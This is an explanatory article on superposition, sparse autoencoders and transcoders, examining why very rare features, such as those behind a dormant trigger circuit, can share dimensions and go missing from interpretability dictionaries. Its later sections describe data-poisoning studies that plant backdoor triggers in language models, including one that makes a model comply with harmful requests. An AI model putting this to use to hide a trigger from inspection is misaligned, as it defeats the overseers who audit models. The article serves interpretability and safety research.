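# Rare features, superposition and the limits of sparse dictionary learning

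## Features, superposition and sparse dictionaries

In superposition, a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains a trained network's behaviour from its internal numbers and weights. A persistent difficulty in this field is that the individual numbers rarely stand for one thing each, which superposition would explain. Researchers usually try to separate the overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rebuilds the network's internal numbers from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. An SAE learns its dictionary from examples, and it tends to miss, merge or split features that have very few, such as a feature that appears in one word out of ten million.

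### Activations and components

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Any such list, taken at one place in the network for one token, is an activation, and its length is the number of dimensions at that place. In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, one list per token runs through the whole stack of layers. Researchers call it the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions to it:

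$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $h$ runs over the layer's attention heads. A head moves information between tokens by weighting the current token and the ones before it, then adding the weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. One common nonlinear function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

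Heads, neurons and MLP layers are components, the parts of the network that its designers built. Training determines what each one does. Since heads and MLP layers only add to the stream, the activation at any depth equals the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this sum as central in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, because it lets researchers split a computation into one contribution per component.

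### Features as directions

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to explain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Earlier work on an image network found a neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A description of the language model neuron that covered only Korean text would be true but would leave out most of what the neuron does.

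Much of the field has therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French, and the working assumption is that the network represents it as a direction. Picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis per number. A direction is an arrow in that space, so much along this axis and so much along that one, and an activation is roughly a sum of arrows:

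$$x \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Feature $i$ has an arrow $v_i$ of length one and a strength $a_i$ on this token, which is zero when the feature is absent. The dot product of $v_i$ and $x$ estimates that strength. Barez and colleagues call this the linear representation hypothesis, and they also require that adding the arrow to the activation change the network's behaviour in the matching way. They list cases that do not fit, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

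Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature, without any superposition. This can happen when feature directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in a plane, each starting along its own neuron's axis. Rotating both directions together by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a reading along one ignores the other feature and no information is lost.

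### Superposition in two dimensions

A plane can hold at most two arrows at right angles to each other, so storing a third feature forces some arrows to overlap. Shi and colleagues' next example sets three arrows 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½. The two false readings are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another. A ReLU sets both to zero, so three features fit in two dimensions with no error as long as they are never negative and appear one at a time.

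If all three features are active at equal strength, their arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this case from one in which no feature is present. Five arrows in a regular pentagon cause even more trouble, because an active feature produces a false reading of about +0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A plain ReLU lets this reading through, so a cut-off has to be set above that value.

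Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, note that the number of almost perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. A residual stream with a few thousand dimensions can therefore hold far more feature directions than it has dimensions, with any two overlapping only slightly. Whether a model learns to use these extra directions in training depends heavily on how often the features are active. Researchers have mapped this relation in a small network, the toy model of superposition.

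Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and neurons that respond to several unrelated features are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated features. A simple calculation suggests why. They consider one on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network can predict A's token perfectly but must guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron. A neuron can respond to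 unrelated features because this lowers the loss, even when no feature directions overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Suppose that the features do lie in superposition and that nobody has a list of them. Recovering them means finding the arrows and also, for each activation, the few strengths that are not zero. There are more unknown strengths than there are numbers in the activation, so the problem is only soluble because most strengths are zero. An SAE learns an approximate solution to both halves together. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the basic form, for an activation $x$ of length $d$ and a dictionary of $n$ entries, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$:

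$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset from the activation, computes one weighted sum for each dictionary entry, and keeps the sums that come out positive. The resulting list $z$ is the sparse code, and each of its $n$ entries is a latent. The right-hand equation is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder scales every column by the latent's value and adds them up. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to lower the following loss, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

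$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily they are penalized. Researchers would rather penalize the number of active latents (the $L_0$ of the literature), but that count does not respond to small changes in the weights, so it gives gradient-based training no useful gradient. Penalizing size instead favors small values even where a feature is clearly present. An SAE could also reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the decoder columns to compensate, so researchers usually hold the columns at length one.

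Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Later designs mostly change how the code becomes sparse. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and drops the $\lambda$ term. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which makes the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more latents than another while the average stays at $k$. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), gives each latent a learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the others to zero. Matryoshka SAEs (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*) nest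 small dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to rebuild the activation on its own, which pushes the earliest latents towards general features.

A transcoder makes one change to the basic recipe, and that is the training target. An SAE has to reproduce the activation that it received. A transcoder receives the input of a component, usually an MLP layer, and has to predict the component's output:

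$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A transcoder's encoder, sparse code and decoder have the same form as a sparse autoencoder's. Researchers can replace an MLP layer with a transcoder, which makes the computation easier to trace. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of a latent in one layer to a latent in a later layer is the earlier latent's value on the present input multiplied by a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. That number is the same for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. However, Shi and colleagues point out that it is a property of the transcoder, and holds for the network only as far as the transcoder matches the MLP layer.

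### Latents, features and firing frequency

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a property that the network represents and for an entry in an SAE's dictionary. Here, "feature" means the property, which was in the network before anyone trained an SAE, and "latent" means the dictionary entry. Shi and colleagues keep to "latent" for dictionary entries because the method sets out to establish that they match features. A feature may have one latent to itself, share a latent with other features, spread over several, or have none.

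The number of latents also doesn't reveal the number of features, since whoever trains the SAE picks the dictionary size beforehand. Shi and colleagues report a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not amount to 30 million features. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining the same SAE from another random start can also produce a substantially different dictionary, although the network has not changed. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether networks consist of features in any deep sense or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

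To explain a latent, researchers commonly collect the passages that activate it most and look for a pattern. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the small open model Pythia-410M, without knowing which of the two each latent came from. They found a recognisable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. Such an explanation is limited by the text searched and relies on the passages that activate the latent most strongly.

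Firing frequency is the share of tokens on which a latent or a feature is active. A latent is active when its value is above zero, so anyone with the SAE can measure its firing frequency directly. This is usually impossible for a feature of a real language model, because the feature's true values are unknown. SAEs are designed so that latents fire rarely. One BatchTopK SAE from Bussmann and colleagues has 12,288 latents, with an average of 32 active per token, so the mean firing frequency is 32/12,288, or about 0.26%. Doubling the number of latents while keeping the same number active halves this mean.

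A dead latent never fires, or fires so rarely that researchers disregard it. Cut-offs vary widely. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while Barez and colleagues give a firing frequency below 0.01% as an example. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is dead by the 0.01% rule but alive by Gao and colleagues' rule, since it fires about a hundred times in 10 million tokens. Even the 10-million-token rule cannot separate a useless latent from one that responds to something very rare. A latent that fires at random once per 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a stretch of that length.

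Dead latents are common. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training the dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues instead reset dead latents towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing poorly.

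Suppose researchers use dictionaries like these to explain every component of a network, and each explanation holds up on ordinary text. The explanations describe only what the components do on the inputs studied. This leaves open whether the network contains a dormant trigger circuit, a mechanism that stays inactive until a particular rare input sets off a behaviour. A safety argument against such a circuit could be that every component has a known job, so none is left over to house it. That argument holds only if components whose ordinary roles are correctly understood can't also produce a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

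## Why rarely active features can share dimensions cheaply

A dormant trigger circuit needs at least one feature that detects the trigger, and that feature would almost never be active. A network could give it a dimension of its own, but sharing one with other features usually hurts performance much less. Overlapping features interfere most when they are active on the same token, and a rare feature is seldom active at the same time as any particular other one. "Rare" here ranges from a few percent of inputs in the toy model to one input in a million in the worked example and about one token in a billion in experiments with planted triggers.

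### What happens as features become rarer

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks so small that they knew every feature in advance. The input is a list of $m$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a hidden layer of only $d$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

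$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the arrow along which feature $i$ enters the hidden layer. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with the same arrow, adds a learned bias $b_i$ and applies a ReLU. Training minimizes the squared errors, weighted by importance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real network's predictions would improve if it represented the feature. It is separate from frequency, so a feature can be rare and still matter a lot when it appears.

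In the simplest demonstration, a network has two dimensions for five features of different importance. If every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular arrows and does not store the other three. When each feature is active on 20% of inputs, the network stores four of them in two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two arrows in each pair point in opposite directions. At 10%, it stores all five, with their arrows arranged as a pentagon. A network without the ReLU never stores more than two, however rare the features are.

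The reason is easiest to see on inputs with a single active feature, which become the main source of error once features are rare. If that feature has strength 1, Elhage and colleagues' loss becomes:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from failing to store features. With no bias, it reaches zero when every arrow has length one. The second is the interference that an active feature $i$ causes for an absent feature $j$. If the two arrows point in opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the pair adds nothing to the loss on these inputs. A slightly negative bias provides the cut-off required for the pentagon. It also lowers the correct readings, so the network has to lengthen the arrows to compensate. Without the ReLU, overlaps of either sign add to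 the loss.

Larger versions behave similarly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the space per feature shrinks as the features get rarer, but stays near half a dimension over a wide range of frequencies because the features form antipodal pairs. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) used 100 features and 20 dimensions. The networks dropped most features when each was active on 30% of inputs or more, and kept all 100 with negligible error from interference when each was active on 2% or less. Elimadi counts a feature as kept if its arrow is longer than 0.01, which is a low threshold.

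In those runs all the features were equally rare, but a single rare feature among more common ones can go unrepresented. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon in which every feature was active on 5% of inputs, then made one of them rarer. The other arrows moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement had no arrow for it, and the four common features formed two antipodal pairs.

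The loss formula suggests why. In a pentagon, each common feature produces false readings on its neighbours whenever it is active. Suppressing these readings adds an amount of loss that does not depend on how often the fifth feature appears, but the benefit of keeping the fifth feature shrinks as that feature gets rarer. So a rare feature can be stored with little added loss only if it has a position where common features produce no false readings when they are active alone.

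### Alternating and simultaneous interference

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two features is active and the network has to register it without registering the other. Simultaneous interference occurs when both are active and the network has to register both.

A cut-off removes alternating interference fairly easily, as in the pentagon, but simultaneous interference is harder to remove. If the arrows of features A and B partly align, the reading along A's arrow is low when only B is active, medium when only A is active, and high when both are active. The network has to ignore the low reading but treat the medium and high readings alike, which a single ReLU-like function does badly.

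Alternating interference and collisions also depend differently on frequency. If two independent features are each active with probability $p$, exactly one is active (alternating interference) with probability $2p(1-p)$, and both are active (a collision) with probability $p^2$. A stored feature helps only when it appears, so its benefit is proportional to $p$. Lowering $p$ from 10% to 0.1% therefore divides the benefit by 100 and the frequency of collisions by 10,000. Alternating interference shrinks only about as fast as the benefit, so rarity doesn't help with it and the readout has to remove it. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether a network uses superposition depends mainly on the harm from collisions, and that this harm is no longer an issue for sufficiently rare, uncorrelated features.

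Features that are either on or off suit superposition better than graded ones, because a weak graded feature can look the same as leakage from a strong neighbour. Mutually exclusive features suit it best, since they are never active together. Gurnee and colleagues' main example is the n-gram, a short fixed sequence of words. "Social security" and "prime factors", for instance, cannot both end on the same token. They trained simple classifiers, each restricted to a few neurons, on seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, they found neurons that each respond to many unrelated n-grams. Several such neurons together identify a particular n-gram, such as "social security". This is expected if rare, mutually exclusive features share neurons. However, they did not count the features, and their argument that features outnumber neurons relies on the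 vast number of names and phrases in internet text.

If superposition is useful because features are rare, networks whose inputs are not sparse should show little of it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, report this for small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They estimate an effective number of features from how an SAE's total activation is spread across its latents, and in these networks the estimate did not exceed the number of neurons. They think this is probably because the inputs are not sparse. But their measure would miss a very rare feature, because a latent that fires once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the total.

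### A worked example with one shared number

In this invented example, a common feature $x_1$ is active with probability $p$ and a rare feature $x_2$ with probability $q$. The features are independent, equally important, and either on (1) or off (0). The network stores both in a single hidden number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and estimates the common feature as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and the rare one as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$.

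| Active features | $h$ | Reading of the common feature | Reading of the rare feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are wrong only in the last row, where both are off by 1. This gives a total squared error of 2 and happens with probability $pq$, so the average squared error from sharing is $2pq$.

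The alternative is to drop the rare feature and use the number for the common one alone. The common feature's reading is then always right. For the rare feature, the best the network can do is output the constant $q$ every time, which gives an average squared error of $q(1-q)$. Sharing is cheaper whenever

$$2pq < q(1-q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad 2p < 1-q.$$

Whether sharing gives a lower loss than dropping the rare feature depends almost entirely on how often the common feature is active, and sharing does better at any frequency up to nearly half of all inputs. With $p = 0.01$ and $q$ at one in a million, the loss is 0.02 millionths from sharing and about 1 millionth from dropping, which is about 50 times larger. Sharing disturbs the common feature once in 100 million inputs, so a test on ordinary data would be very unlikely to reveal that another feature uses the same number.

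If the common feature is instead 100 times more important, a collision adds 101 to the loss rather than 2, so sharing has an expected loss of $101pq$, or 1.01 millionths. Dropping the rare feature still has an expected loss of about 1 millionth, so it is now slightly better. The two options are equal when the importance ratio is about 99.

However, the network can reduce the damage by storing the rare feature at a smaller scale. Let $h = x_1 - 0.1x_2$, and read the rare feature as $\text{ReLU}(-10h)$. Each feature still reads correctly when it is active alone. When both are active, $h$ is 0.9, so the common feature loses only a tenth of its strength. This error adds $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$ to the loss, and missing the rare feature adds another 1. The expected loss is therefore $2pq$ again, and sharing again reduces the loss by a factor of 50. But the factor of 10 in the readout also amplifies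 any noise in $h$.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar arrangement in networks trained to compute absolute values. In an idealized version, one neuron takes in two features with weights 2 and −½, and the network reads them out with weights ½ and 2. One feature then interferes strongly with the other but receives little interference back, and a second neuron suppresses the affected reading where the interference would do the most harm.

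Correlation can change the result more than importance does. Let $r$ be the probability that the common feature is active given that the rare one is. Collisions then happen with probability $qr$, and if the common feature is $I$ times as important as the rare one, sharing is cheaper when

$$(I+1)\,r < 1-q.$$

The two features are independent when $r = p$. If the common feature accompanies the rare one 60% of the time and the two are equally important, sharing adds a loss of 1.2 millionths, which is more than the loss from dropping the rare feature, even though collisions are still extremely rare. If the two never occur together, sharing adds no loss, however important they are.

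The trained toy networks show the same pattern. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to have perpendicular arrows. When there are too few dimensions for that, their arrows lie side by side, and with even fewer dimensions the two merge into a single arrow for their combination. Features that never occur together tend to have opposite arrows. A trigger feature would therefore cause the least error if its arrow were opposite that of a feature that doesn't occur with the trigger. Gurnee and colleagues expect there to be many such features, because even an important and common feature probably has rare features that seldom occur with it, and a network may store it in superposition with them.

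### Many small overlaps

In a real activation with thousands of dimensions, a feature can overlap slightly with many others. The dot product of two random unit vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each about $1/d$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, so the typical overlap is $\sqrt{d}/d = 1/\sqrt{d}$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1, their overlaps partly cancel, and the noise in reading any one feature is about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

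A rare feature adds to this noise only when it is active, so it does little harm to the others. Its own reading needs to be very clean, though. As another illustration, take an on/off feature that is active on one token in a million, with a cut-off at half its full strength. With 25 other features active, the noise is about 0.08 and a false reading occurs roughly once in 10 billion tokens. With 100 active, the noise is about 0.16 and the false readings rise to about 700 per million tokens, against one true appearance. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 leaves about one false reading for every six or seven true appearances, but misses a tenth of them. (These figures assume random arrows and normally distributed noise.)

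Trained networks can do better than placing arrows at random. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, two sets of ten correlated features shared the same ten dimensions. Within each set, the arrows were nearly perpendicular, so features that were active together barely interfered with each other. The overlaps were between features from different sets.

### Computing with overlapping features

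A trigger circuit has to compute with features as well as store them. If the trigger is a phrase, some component has to detect that several words occur together, which is a logical AND. Gurnee and colleagues expect computation in superposition to be more complicated than storage, because each neuron's nonlinear function adds interference beyond that caused by overlapping feature directions.

In a simple test by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, the direct method takes two neurons per feature, so the network's 40 neurons were enough for only 20 features by that method. When the features were common, each neuron was used for a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons were used for several, and at a frequency of 0.1% all of them were used for many.

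At frequencies in between, many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its primary feature, so a description based on them would miss the secondary features. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a later toy-model study, argues that in experiments of this design, computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from other kinds of compressed computation when the hidden layer is narrower than the input.

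Mathematical proofs avoid this difficulty by constructing the network explicitly. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers $m$ on/off features, only a few of which are active at once, and a layer that must compute the AND of every pair. The direct method uses one neuron per pair to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

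Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates the AND of that pair. If both features are active, all of those neurons fire. Otherwise, other active features may make a few of them fire, but the average stays close to zero. The error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ neurons. Even when the inputs are already in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows only about as $\sqrt{m}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues extend the method to ANDs of more than two features, which a trigger phrase of several words would require.

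They also prove that you can approximately read every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. They therefore caution that being able to read a feature from an activation is weak evidence that the network uses it.

The small errors can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues prevent this by inserting error-correction layers, which double the network's depth. Their guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that have few active features. This exception is reasonable for most purposes, but a trigger may be among the excluded inputs.

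Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that $d$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ features, for a class of problems that includes pairwise ANDs. The main step is a counting argument. Different lists of ANDs need different weights, and there are so many possible lists of $m$ ANDs that the weights must hold on the order of $m\log m$ bits. A layer of $d$ neurons has about $d^2$ weights with a fixed number of bits each, so $m\log m$ can be at most on the order of $d^2$. The limit on computed features is far below the exponential number that $d$ neurons can store, but far above one per neuron. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit.

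These results assume on/off features with few active at a time. They are also asymptotic, so they describe how the requirements grow in large networks but leave the constants open. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take many values and may not all be sparse. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in small networks trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that training can reach such solutions. For large language models, the proofs show only that a rare AND could share neurons with everyday computation.

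### Whether training would store something so rare

One objection is that the rare feature might never form in training because the gain from storing it is so small. In the worked example, storing it lowers the average loss by about one millionth, and in the pentagon experiment, a network dropped a feature that was only 2.5 times rarer than its neighbours.

However, language models do learn very rare things. Elhage and colleagues observe that the models have learned about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of their own team, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. How much a feature lowers the average loss depends on how much it helps each time as well as how often it is active, and a rare feature can greatly improve the few predictions it affects.

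Planted triggers provide a more direct test. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

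The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, rose by 50 after the trigger. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, and the trigger occurred about once per billion tokens, a thousand times less often than the rare feature in the worked example. At that rate, the 8 billion activations on which Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries would include about eight occurrences.

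Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a trigger that switches its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. Similar-looking strings did not set off the trigger. When they packed many poisoned samples into each training batch, the attack needed more of them, and they suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. Success also depended on the absolute number of poisoned samples in fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests.

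This weakens the objection considerably. The toy calculation compares average losses after training, so a feature becomes less worthwhile as clean data dilutes it. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, varying the dilution more than twentyfold made little difference. When they continued training the Pythia model on clean data alone, the planted behaviour's success rate slowly declined, at a pace that varied with how they had inserted the poison. Their experiments measure only behaviour, so they show that training stores something this rare, but not whether it does so in superposition.

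Very few examples may not be enough to teach a model a trigger. In a footnote to *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report testing the released Apertus models, whose training text contained 50 planted conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to teach a trigger for answering in German. The trigger did not work reliably in preliminary tests. Antoun and colleagues suggest the very small number of examples as a plausible explanation, which fits with the failure of 100 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But the models, triggers and planted behaviours all differ between the two studies, and later training on clean data could also have weakened a trigger that had once worked.

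## Missing features: how frequency decides what a dictionary learns

A model can learn a feature that appears once in a billion tokens, but a researcher using an SAE will find it only if the SAE has learned it too. A latent tracks a feature if it is active on most of the tokens where the feature is active and on few others. A dictionary omits a feature when no latent tracks it. Omission differs from merging, in which a latent covers the feature together with something else, and from splitting, in which latents each cover only part of the feature.

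On artificial data, where researchers know the true features, they usually check both direction and detection. For direction, they take the dot product of the latent's decoder column and the feature's arrow, which is 1 for a perfect match if both have length one. For detection, they use the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The precision $P$ is the share of the latent's active tokens on which the feature is present. The recall $R$ is the share of the feature's tokens on which the latent is active. F1 suits rare features better than accuracy. If a feature is active on one token in a million, a latent that never fires has an accuracy of 99.9999% but an F1 of zero.

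A rare feature can go missing because the dictionary has too few latents, training corrects its latent too slowly, the training text contains too few examples, or the encoder detects the feature inaccurately. These causes need different remedies. For instance, a wider dictionary helps only if there are too few latents, and more passes over the same text help only if training corrects the latent too slowly.

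### Limited width

Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $m$, and its arrow hardly overlaps with the others. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction misses a piece of length $m$ on each of those tokens. A latent that reproduces the feature perfectly therefore lowers the average squared error by

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = p\,m^2.$$

An SAE with $n$ latents gets the lowest loss by using them for the $n$ features with the largest $pm^2$, where $p$ is a feature's frequency and $m$ is its strength. A feature 10,000 times rarer than another has to be 100 times stronger to reduce the loss as much. An $L_1$ penalty with coefficient $\lambda$ lowers this reduction to $p(m-\lambda/2)^2$, or to zero if $m$ is below $\lambda/2$, so it also excludes weak features, however common they are.

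The formula has no term for importance. A network may keep a rare feature because it greatly improves a few predictions, but the SAE's loss depends only on how large the feature is in the activation. A trigger feature could determine the model's whole output, but representing it would barely reduce the SAE's loss if it adds only modestly to the activation on one token in a billion. The same is true for a transcoder, where $m$ is the size of the feature's effect on the component's output.

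The width a dictionary needs depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the item at rank $i$ has a frequency of about $c/i$ for some constant $c$. If features of equal strength follow the same law, a dictionary of $n$ latents learns features down to a frequency of about $c/n$, and has to double in size to learn features half as common. This estimate is optimistic because some latents die and others subdivide common features.

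The best-known evidence for such a relation comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's study of dictionaries with millions of latents. It estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion latents, according to *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024). The calculation above gives the same answer if $c$ is close to 1.

Chris Olah developed the point in an essay in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A dictionary that learned 13 million features had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude, the model under study, could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah reasoned that each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least 100 times as many features as the dictionary had found, or more than a billion. He called the missing features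 a kind of dark matter and thought they might be the vast majority.

The essay is informal, and its estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. The model might instead represent a shop with a combination of features for its name, street and type of business, in which case far fewer features would be missing. Olah also left open whether a much more efficient kind of dictionary learning could recover the missing features.

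Extra latents can also have a drawback. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) tested SAEs on two image models. Wider dictionaries matched human-annotated concepts better, but the matched latents tended to respond less reliably when only the concept in the picture changed.

### Slow learning

Even with a latent available for every feature, training may not get the rare ones right in time. Suppose a latent already fires on the right tokens, but its decoder column is off by an error $\delta$. On a token where the feature is active, gradient descent corrects the column by an amount proportional to $\delta$. On all other tokens the latent is zero and the column stays where it is. The average correction is therefore proportional to $p\,\delta$, and the error shrinks as

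$$\delta(t) = \delta(0)\,e^{-\eta p t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the training time. At one token in a million, this takes 10,000 times as long as at one in a hundred.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, extend this argument to a whole dictionary. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that each activation is a sum of decoder columns, which on/off latents select, plus Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. It considers a single batch of activations and holds fixed the model's estimates of which latents are active. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of decoder columns and $\Phi^*$ the best possible one for the batch. The matrix $E$ records how often each pair of latents is active together, so its diagonal entries are the latents' own firing frequencies $\rho_i$. Under ordinary gradient descent,

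$$\dot{\Phi} = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*)\,E.$$

The error along each eigenvector of $E$ shrinks at a rate proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. Every diagonal entry of $E$ lies between its smallest and largest eigenvalues. The error therefore takes at least $\rho_{\max}/\rho_{\min}$ times as long to shrink by a given proportion in the slowest direction as in the fastest.

The theorem also covers a remedy, the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the probability distribution that the model describes. For this decoder, rescaling means multiplying by the inverse of a matrix $E_p$, which has the same form as $E$ but comes from the model's prior expectations instead of the batch. If $E_p$ equals $E$ and is invertible, the two cancel:

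$$\dot{\Phi} = -\eta\,(\Phi - \Phi^*).$$

All errors then shrink at the same rate, however rare the feature. The two matrices will rarely match exactly, but Vafaii and colleagues show that if $E$ stays within a proportion $\varepsilon$ of $E_p$, every error, measured with a suitable weighting, shrinks at at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the ideal rate.

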